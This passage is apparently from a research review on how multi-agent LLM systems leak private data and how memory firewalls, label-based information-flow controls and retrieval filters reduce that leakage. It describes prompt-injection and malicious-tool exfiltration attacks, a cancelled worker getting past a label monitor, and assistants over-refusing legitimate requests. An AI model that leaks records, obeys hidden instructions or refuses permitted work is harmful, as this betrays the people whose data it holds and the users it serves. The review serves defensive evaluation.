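AgentLeak defines a leak much more broadly than Margalit and colleagues do for MemClaw. If the finance agent sends the planning agent a whole billing note when planning needs only the words "on hold until Thursday", AgentLeak counts this as a leak, even though planning is allowed to read the note. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this strict standard by citing privacy laws that require organisations to limit internal sharing, but they state that over-sharing between trusted agents is not in itself a breach of confidentiality. The 68.8% therefore measures how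 much unnecessary material circulates, not how often an agent receives something it isn't allowed to read. It still matters to a firewall's operator, because every extra copy sits in a message or log that the firewall doesn't check.

The rates also varied widely by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked information in its messages to the other agent in 28.1% of traces, and Mistral Large did in 96.2%. All five models leaked more in messages than in final outputs. They all date from 2024, so the averages are weak evidence about current models.

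The paper is inconsistent about how much information leaks without an attacker. In its main data, the leak rate for messages in harmless scenarios is 69.3%, about the same as with attacks. A smaller test of four frameworks found rates of 28–35%. The paper attributes these lower rates to the absence of attacks, but the 69.3% rate was also measured without attacks. The difference more likely comes from the choice of scenarios and software.

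Filters on the final output did not reduce leaks through the internal channels, messages and memory. In one set of harmless scenarios, such a filter cut output leaks from 48% to 1%, while the internal rate stayed at 31%. The researchers then built a prototype that also removed unneeded fields from messages and memory writes. Over 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The benchmark supplied the list of fields each task needed. A company would have to work that out for every kind of task, which is probably the harder part.

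### Newer tests of over-sharing

*The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, tested whether models are less careful when they write to other agents. Four models received the same sensitive data and privacy policy, and only the sentence describing the recipient changed. In plain text, they leaked in 83.3% of cases when the recipient was a human and in 94.8% when it was an AI agent. The scenarios were designed to provoke leaks, and in a milder set the rate was 12%. When the models had to answer in a structured data format, the difference between human and AI recipients almost disappeared.

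A closer test with GPT-4o suggests that the recipient's technical role matters more than whether the recipient is a human or an agent. The model disclosed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an agent, and the difference between the last two could be chance. A similar test on Llama 3.3 70B found no significant effect. This work comes from the same team as AgentLeak and uses the same generation of models, so it doesn't independently confirm AgentLeak's rates.

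In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) recorded who received the information, which is closer to what a firewall has to control. They ran 485 scenarios with groups of 2 to 10 agents, arranged as a coordinator with workers, as equals, or as a hierarchy. Protected values surfaced somewhere in 60.6–62.8% of runs, whatever the arrangement, but the share of runs in which they reached an agent that the larger arrangement had added ranged from 0% to 52.2%.

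The smallest group's leakage rate is 0% by construction, because it has no added agents and the study treats every added agent as unauthorised. In a real company, some of the added agents would have a right to the information. But the result still shows that adding a third agent can turn a harmless disclosure between two agents into a forbidden one, even when no model, record or rule has changed. Leakage varied even more with the choice of software framework, by a factor of 150.

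Their defence, Recons, checks information as it moves between agents. It looks for protected values in a message, determines whether this particular recipient may have them, and disguises or removes those it may not. They compared it with removing every protected value:

| Defence | Unauthorised disclosures that remained | Authorised disclosures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | not applicable |
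| Remove every protected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Recons | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Recons protected almost as well as full removal and kept far more of the legitimate communication. But with both methods, more than a quarter of the unauthorised disclosures still got through. In 95.5% of these cases, the software had failed to recognise the protected value, for example because an agent had paraphrased it. A filter that searches for a disputed invoice would find little to match in a message from finance saying that "accounts would rather we waited".

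These studies don't show how the problem changes as models improve. *Loose Lips* (2026) points out that earlier multi-agent benchmarks don't separate the effects of a model's capability, reasoning mode and role, and introduces a benchmark of agent dialogues meant to do so.

### What reaches outside tools

Messages between agents stay inside the company, but a tool call may send data outside it. In a smaller AgentLeak test with 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to tools in 62–86% of scenarios.

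In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what a malicious tool could collect this way. Their agents used GPT-5 mini and kept each user's long-term memory separate, so no user could search another's. A malicious tool connected to the agent obtained 47.0% of the stored records when users triggered it 20 times, and 80.0% when there was no limit on triggers.

The agent read only memories it was entitled to read for that user and then included them in its calls to the tool, so the isolation never failed. Separate stores would not have helped, because the agent that sent the data out had legitimate access to it. The attack does require someone to connect a malicious tool, and the figures come from controlled simulations. An operator can reduce the risk by vetting tools and limiting what data each may receive. A parcel-tracking service, for example, needs a tracking number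 and nothing from memory.

### Labels that follow data to the tool call

A restriction on what an agent may pass to a tool is easy to enforce when the permitted argument is a number, but not when it is free text, such as the body of an email, because the system then has to know which records the text came from. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, carry the source data's labels through to the tool call and check them there.

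CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the steps:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
2. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and with who may read it.
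4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tags of the arguments and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a finance employee asks for an email telling the customer the new delivery date. The program looks up the date and sends it, which the policy allows because the customer is one of the date's readers. If the program also put a value from the billing note into the email, the policy would deny the call, because the customer isn't one of that value's readers. An instruction hidden in an old email from the customer couldn't change the program, because the planning model never receives that email.

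Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses its next step after seeing the result of the last one. It applies two rules to a tool call. If the call has consequences, such as a payment, the decision to make it must rest on trusted data only. If the call sends information to recipients $R$, and the set $S$ contains everyone who may read that information, then

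$$R \subseteq S$$

must hold. For the finance agent, the second rule works out as follows:

| Message | Who may read its contents | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing note, quoted | finance, planning | planning | allowed |
| Billing note, quoted | finance, planning | support | blocked |
| Delivery date from the calendar | support, finance, planning | support | allowed |

The third row is harder to achieve than it looks because, once a model has read the billing note, label propagation applies the note's restrictions to everything the model writes afterward. The agent could then no longer send support even a delivery date. To avoid this, Fides can store a restricted result under a variable name and show the model only the name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

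When the model needs to know something about the hidden text before it can continue, it can have a quarantined model answer a question about the text in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may accept such an answer where it would reject free text, because a single bit can't carry an attacker's instructions. This restriction protects secrets less well, because a yes or no can reveal whether the account is on hold, which finance wants to keep from support.

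### What the checks cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks. With GPT-4o and the policy checks switched off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against Fides. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's scoring still recorded a few successes, but the researchers examined them by hand and ruled them out, for instance because the policy had blocked the harmful call.

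The labels in this test were close to ideal. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked every data field that at least one of its attacks used as untrusted. A company labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields attacks would use.

Since both agents were safe with the checks on, the useful comparison is how many tasks they still completed when nobody attacked:

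| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the basic agent with checks 42%, and Fides with checks 50%. The paper emphasises Fides's 8-point gain over the basic agent with checks, but an operator who has no protection now would first notice the 34-point drop from 84%.

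Some of this loss is due to the model. GPT-4o often confused variable names or read restricted data it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model from the same period, the advantage over the basic agent with checks grew to 16%, and completion on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Current models should do better still.

Other failures will remain no matter how good the model is. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. Fides treats the file as untrusted and blocks the payment, as the policy requires. A finance agent that pays emailed invoices would have the same problem, and a person would have to approve the payments.

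### What labels at the tool call leave open

Fides controls where data goes, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's actions, so support could still conclude from a stopped delivery that the account is on hold. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because they consider noninterference too restrictive. They prove a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, which covers only direct flows of data. They also leave timing and message length out of their model.

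*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) observes that CaMeL's restricted Python keeps features such as dynamic typing and exceptions, which make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

Both systems also depend on correct labels. Fides assumes an email's readers are its sender and recipients, although one of them may have since shared it more widely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the size of the labelled unit as another open problem, because a model reads its context as one stream of text that may mix many sources. AgentKernel tries to make that unit smaller.

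Later designs are meant to block less. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a helper agent call tools even after it has read untrusted text, which the two-model pattern forbids. It uses labels to limit which calls the helper can make. *Agent libOS* (2026) checks permissions and labels wherever the agent touches an outside service. It doesn't require a plan made from trusted data, but it also doesn't claim to prevent hostile text from redirecting the agent.

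Labels also don't record whose authority an agent is using. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested a simple label-based monitor by having a worker try to send its data after the task was cancelled. The monitor allowed all five attempts because the data was still allowed to go to that destination. Their own monitor, which tracks grants, blocked all five.

A label also doesn't bind the recipient. *Agent libOS* states that it doesn't control a recipient after delivery. If finance sends the billing note to planning, a permitted recipient, the label protects the text only if planning's software reads and enforces the label. If a manager then copies a sentence from the note into a chat with the support team, the label isn't copied with it.

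## How much does policy filtering reduce leakage in tests, and what does it cost?

The results depend mainly on how strict the filter is and how clear the permissions are. When every record has a correct label, a filter that applies the labels before the search keeps all forbidden records out of the agent's context. Filters do less well when permissions depend on the situation. In GateMem, a benchmark built around such permissions, policy-aware retrieval cut the rate of unauthorised disclosures from about 30% to 18% on average, but it also cut the share of legitimate questions answered correctly from about 50% to 39%.

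### How GateMem works

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GateMem*, tested one assistant that serves many people from a common memory. The people play the part that the support, finance and planning agents play in the example company: each may know some of what the others have told the assistant. The benchmark has 91 episodes and 2,218 questions in four domains:

| Domain | Episodes | Questions | People who ask | Examples of protected facts |
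|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 21 | 579 | physicians, nurses, patients, relatives, pharmacists | lab results, medication |
| Office | 17 | 547 | project managers, engineers, finance and legal staff, contractors | commercial terms, staffing decisions |
| Education | 30 | 540 | students, professors, advisors, registrars, parents | grades, scholarship decisions |
| Household | 23 | 552 | residents, partners, children, caregivers, technicians | access codes, care routines |

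Each episode is an invented conversation, averaging about 223 turns and 13 people. Facts and permissions change during the conversation, and someone asks the assistant to forget a detail. The assistant processes the turns in order. At checkpoints, the benchmark pauses the conversation and asks a question in the name of an identified person. The prompt always includes the access policy and that person's role, but not whether the question is legitimate.

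Three rates summarise the answers:

- Utility, $U$, is the share of 728 legitimate questions that the assistant answers completely.
- The access violation rate, $A$, is the share of 727 forbidden questions to which the answer discloses a protected fact.
- The forgetting failure rate, $F$, is the share of 763 questions about deleted facts to which the answer reveals or confirms the fact.

The paper's formulas for $A$ and $F$ also count the wrong type of response as a failure, such as a refusal when the assistant should have said it has no such memory, but the main results count only disclosed content.

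Ren and colleagues combine the rates into one score:

$$\text{score} = U\,(1-A)\,(1-F)$$

With GPT-5.4 and plain retrieval in the medical domain, $U$ is 64.8%, $A$ is 25.0% and $F$ is 7.9%, so

$$0.648 \times 0.750 \times 0.921 \approx 0.448$$

The unrounded rates give the paper's figure of 44.7%. Because the score is a product, an assistant that refuses everything or leaks every secret scores 0.

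### Plain and policy-aware retrieval

Plain retrieval gives the model the 20 conversation turns most similar to the question. Policy-aware retrieval also takes into account who is asking and what the policy allows. A third method skips retrieval and puts the whole history in the prompt. The table compares them in three settings:

| Setting | Method | Utility | Access violations | Forgetting failures | Score |
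|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-5.4 | Plain | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| | Policy-aware | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8% |
| | Whole history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1% |
| Office, GPT-5.4 | Plain | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
| | Policy-aware | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
| | Whole history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| Household, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Plain | 58.2% | 19.0% | 12.0% | 41.5% |
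| | Policy-aware | 41.3% | 19.6% | 12.5% | 29.1% |
| | Whole history | 85.3% | 17.9% | 2.2% | 68.5% |

In the medical domain, policy-aware retrieval prevented 27 of 48 unauthorised disclosures but also lost 58 of 136 correct answers, which lowered the combined score. A hospital that considers a leak much worse than an unhelpful answer might still prefer the filter, so the separate rates are more informative than the score.

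The office results were better, with 17 fewer disclosures and three more correct answers. In the household domain with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the filter increased disclosures from 35 to 36 and reduced correct answers by 31.

The household result is an exception. Ren and colleagues tested six models in four domains, and policy-aware retrieval had fewer access violations than plain retrieval in 23 of the 24 combinations. Utility fell in 18 of them, but it rose slightly for all but one model in the office domain.

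Putting the whole history in the prompt gave the best score in 21 of the 24 combinations, although it filters nothing. A model with the full conversation can find the consent, correction or deletion request that settles a question, while a search may miss it. But this method relies on the model to withhold forbidden facts. GPT-5.4 withheld them about as well as policy-aware retrieval did in the medical domain, but much less well in the office domain. With Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a weaker model, office violations reached 69.0%. The method also works only for a small store. GateMem's version holds at most 300 turns, and a company's agents could write that many records in a day.

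### What the policy-aware method removes

It is unclear whether GateMem tested a filter or only a model with better information about the rules, because Ren and colleagues describe the method in two ways. In the text of their appendix, they write that access metadata makes the relevant restrictions more noticeable to the model, without a dedicated governance mechanism. In their tables of settings, the method filters turns by requester and policy, so the model may receive fewer than 20 turns.

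With GPT-4o-mini, policy-aware retrieval used fewer prompt tokens (the word fragments that models process) than plain retrieval: 26% fewer in the medical domain, 20% in education, 8% in the household domain and 6% in the office domain. Utility fell in the two domains with the largest reductions, medical and education, and rose slightly in the other two. The smaller prompts suggest that the method does remove records, and the removals probably explain much of the lost utility.

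The paper doesn't state the rule that decides which turns to remove. The rule lets some protected facts through, because a model that never received a fact, or anything that implied it, could disclose it only by guessing. The 10.9% violation rate in the medical domain therefore reflects both a loose filter and one model's tendency to withhold protected facts it received, so it isn't an estimate for a strict filter. A strict filter might leak far less, but only if someone could specify which of an episode's turns each person may see.

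### Questions that still leak

Blunt requests from people with no connection to a case caused relatively few of the leaks. In the medical domain, many leaks came from people with some legitimate role, such as a clinician not assigned to the patient, or from questions that invite the assistant to infer something.

In one example, a relative asks whether a patient is the one in dermatology or the one with the chart for a sexually transmitted infection, and the assistant should refuse to answer. A-MEM, a research memory system, labelled its answer as redacted but confirmed that the patient was the one with the infection chart. ReMeM, another research memory system, gave the patient's full name and said she was under infectious disease, not dermatology. An audit that counted how often the assistant chose a restricted response would have recorded both answers as safe.

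Yes-or-no questions can also reveal deleted information. Suppose a pharmacist asks whether a deleted instruction was to ask for a certain house manager after 6 pm. Answering "yes" discloses the instruction without repeating any of its words, so an output filter that searches for the deleted text finds nothing. A refusal can also confirm a fact. If a customer asks the support agent whether the March invoice caused the hold, the reply "I can't discuss the invoice dispute" confirms that there is a dispute.

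Fixed rules work poorly on GateMem because permission depends on the person's role, their relationship to the case, the kind of fact and what has happened since. A relative may be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the lab result, and one turn of conversation may contain both. Keeping the turn can leak the result, while removing it prevents the relative from getting the appointment time. People also grant consent and request deletion in ordinary sentences. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran GateMem's retrieval code and found no explicit deletion operations in the released data for a filter to follow. A firewall would first have to turn each statement of consent or deletion request into a rule, and an error at that stage would affect every later request.

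### Over-refusal, delay and the quality of the evidence

Some of the misses are over-refusals, in which the assistant refuses or redacts an answer that the person is entitled to. GateMem measures over-refusal as the share of legitimate questions that don't get an ordinary answer. In one case, a pharmacist asked for a patient's current medication, which he was allowed to see, and the assistant using the policy-aware method replied that he had no access. With GPT-4o-mini in the medical domain, this method refused more legitimate questions than the whole-history method.

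Retrieval also causes misses. GPT-5.4's medical utility was 91.4% with the whole history, 64.8% with plain retrieval and 37.1% with policy-aware retrieval, so retrieval and filtering each lowered it by about 27 points. In education, plain retrieval reached only 32.8%, against 85.6% for the whole history, and most of the misses were unrelated to access rules.

Filtering added no noticeable delay. Using GPT-4o-mini, a medical question took 11.1 seconds with policy-aware retrieval and 11.8 seconds with plain retrieval, including the time to store the conversation. The whole-history method took 4.2 seconds but used 2.6 times as many tokens as plain retrieval. ReMeM, which builds a graph of past events, took up to 267 seconds per education question.

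Language models helped write the episodes, and about two thirds of the questions test for a leak, so the violation rates don't measure how often an assistant would leak in ordinary use. If one question in a hundred at a real hospital were forbidden, a violation rate of 10.9% would mean about one disclosure per thousand questions.

GPT-4o graded the answers. Human reviewers checked 289 of its judgements from one run and agreed with at least 97.7% on every measure. The reviewers used the same list of protected facts as GPT-4o, so the check shows that it applied the list well but doesn't test whether the list was complete.

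### Permitted facts in the wrong message

GateMem is about who may know a fact. CI-Work and CIMemories test whether an agent that legitimately knows a fact uses it only where appropriate. Both follow contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether information should be shared depends on the people involved and the purpose, so no fact is simply public or private.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026) gave workplace agents four facts they needed for each task and four sensitive ones they didn't. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Agents that conveyed more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more of the sensitive ones (correlation 0.40). Messages within the company generally leaked more than messages to outsiders, and messages to superiors leaked more than messages to subordinates. GPT-5.2 both generated the scenarios and evaluated the results,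 and several of the models tested are now old.

CIMemories, by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, tests personal assistants. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it puts invented user profiles in memory, sets tasks such as applying for a bank loan, and labels whether each fact belongs in each task. Medical history, for example, doesn't belong in the loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 69% on frontier models.

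Leaks also accumulate. *It Takes Two* (2026) used CIMemories to measure how many facts a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had ever disclosed inappropriately. The share reached about 26% after 48 tasks. If each task were independent, a chance of only 0.6% per fact and task would produce that total:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0063)^{48} \approx 0.26$$

Special training kept the share below 5%, but *Privacy Collapse* found that models fine-tuned only to be more helpful began to disclose private details where they were irrelevant. Operators should therefore repeat their tests whenever the model changes.

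A scope filter wouldn't change these results, because the agent is allowed to read every fact involved. A rule that also depended on the task could help. It might hide the medical history whenever the assistant works on a loan, but somebody would have to list the tasks and decide which facts each one needs.

### Tests of strict filters

Three studies from September and October 2026 tested filters with explicit rules about whose records an agent may use:

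| Study | Filter | Forbidden material | Useful material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Search only the user's own records | Other users' records fell from 8.4% of the results to 0% | Needed records found rose from 43.2% to 53.3% |
| Liu | Admit a record only if everyone present may see it | Contexts with a forbidden record fell from 82% to 0% | Needed records found rose by 30 points |
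| *SAFE-Mem* | Isolate every user | No attack took effect | 71.4% of useful memories were lost |

Wang and colleagues tested their filter on 3,767 questions from two public memory benchmarks. It improved the search because other users' records no longer took up places in the top 20. When the researchers replaced the filtered records with a random selection of about the same size, the search found only 6.1% of the needed records, so the improvement came from the labels and not from searching fewer records. Filtering after the search worked almost as well when the system fetched 500 candidates first, but the system had to compare each question with about 58 times as many records.

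The test design favours the filter because every record needed for an answer belonged to the person asking. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), people could also share records. Liu generated 10,000 conversations with several participants and labelled each record with the people present when it was made. None of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden record. The rule guarantees this result if the labels and identities are correct and nothing bypasses the check, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The gain in useful results is better evidence about whether filtering makes results less useful, because the rule doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

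Isolation removed many useful memories in *SAFE-Mem* (2026), where users of a medical records agent benefited from each other's memories. The paper's method lets users share memories but checks whether the user has authority for each action. If a patient identifier appears only in another user's records, the agent may not act on it. The method also stopped every attack, and it removed only 2.0% of the useful memories. Without this scope check, 44.4% of the attacks took effect. A strict filter thus seems to remove more useful memories when more of them come from others. In the example company, complete isolation would be a poor choice because of the delivery calendar.

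#### Newer models as filters

Wang and colleagues also tested whether newer models could identify which records to exclude from the text alone, without labels. In 72 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 23.2% of the known violations and wrongly rejected 5.9% of the records needed for an answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash caught 4.9% and wrongly rejected 2.0%. When the loss of needed records was limited to 1%, GPT-5.6 Sol caught no violations, and no setting of Gemini 3.6 Flash met the limit. These results suggest that using a stronger model does not remove the need to know whose record it is.

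Newer models are better at not disclosing a forbidden record that has reached their prompt. In 16 constructed scenarios, a relevant but forbidden record in the prompt didn't increase disclosure for GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.6 Flash. It increased disclosure by 15.6 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 12.5 points for Claude Opus 5, though the increase for Claude Opus 5 could be due to chance. The test counted a disclosure only if the response contained an exact marker word, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

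Where a control acts also matters. In their study of revoked policies, Shen and colleagues found that the two controls that worked fully both acted before the agent read anything. A check on the agent's tool commands did no better than no defence. It refused only 9 of 360 runs, because the revoked policy led to actions that the check didn't classify as dangerous.

### What a convincing test would need

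A test of a shared store should measure both the records that enter each agent's context and the facts its messages reveal. Liu points out that a model can give an acceptable answer while its context contains a forbidden fact, so checking only the answers can miss a filter failure. Checking only the context can also miss leaks, because an agent can infer forbidden facts from permitted records.

Tests should also run the same attacks without the firewall. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, was meant to show whether a memory filter reduces harmful retrievals. It couldn't, because the rate of harmful memories was zero in every condition and the researchers never ran the version without the filter's extra checks.

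Tests should report leaks and misses together, preferably comparing methods at the same level of usefulness. In GateMem's household domain with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the memory system Mem0 had a lower violation rate than the whole-history method (15.2% against 17.9%), but it answered far fewer legitimate questions (19.6% against 85.3%). Wang and colleagues avoid this kind of misleading comparison by measuring each method at the point where it has found 80% of the needed records. If a method never reaches 80% on a question, their combined measure gives it the worst possible value for that question.

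The attackers should know the rules and adapt to them, which the hand-picked cases in OWASP's benchmark didn't do. They should also get more than one attempt. If each question has a 10.9% chance of causing a leak, and ten rewordings are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - 0.109)^{10} \approx 0.68$$

Real rewordings aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a test that asks each question once can't measure it.

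GateMem has only one assistant, so it can't detect leaks in messages between agents, which AgentLeak found. It also tests the memory only through questions, whereas the MemClaw probes found different faults in search and in fetching by identifier. *PerMIT* (2026) gives another reason to test every route. A policy-based defence let 2 of 20 attacks through with each of two memory systems, although its rules were supposed to block these attacks. In the code, the email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one component, but the check on outgoing emails used another component, where the session was still marked as trusted.

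Tests of policy filtering should include some wrong labels, since some will be wrong in practice. When Wang and colleagues gave 10% of records a missing or incorrect owner, filtering by owner was still at least as good as searching everything, but at 20% it was worse.

A test with more forbidden attempts can support a stronger claim. By the same calculation as for the 15 benign cases in OWASP's benchmark, a tester needs 299 independent attempts without a leak to conclude with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. The attempts should cover different records, agents and routes, because repeating one search 3,000 times mostly tests the same code.

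Finally, a firewall's developers shouldn't see the test answers in advance. The GateMem repository includes the expected responses and protected facts alongside the questions, with a request that researchers not use them during a test. GateMem's *Memory Governance Leaderboard* distinguishes self-reported results from reproduced and audited ones, which helps, but a developer could still tune a filter to the published questions. A company choosing a firewall would learn more from questions based on its own permissions and kept from the vendor until the test.
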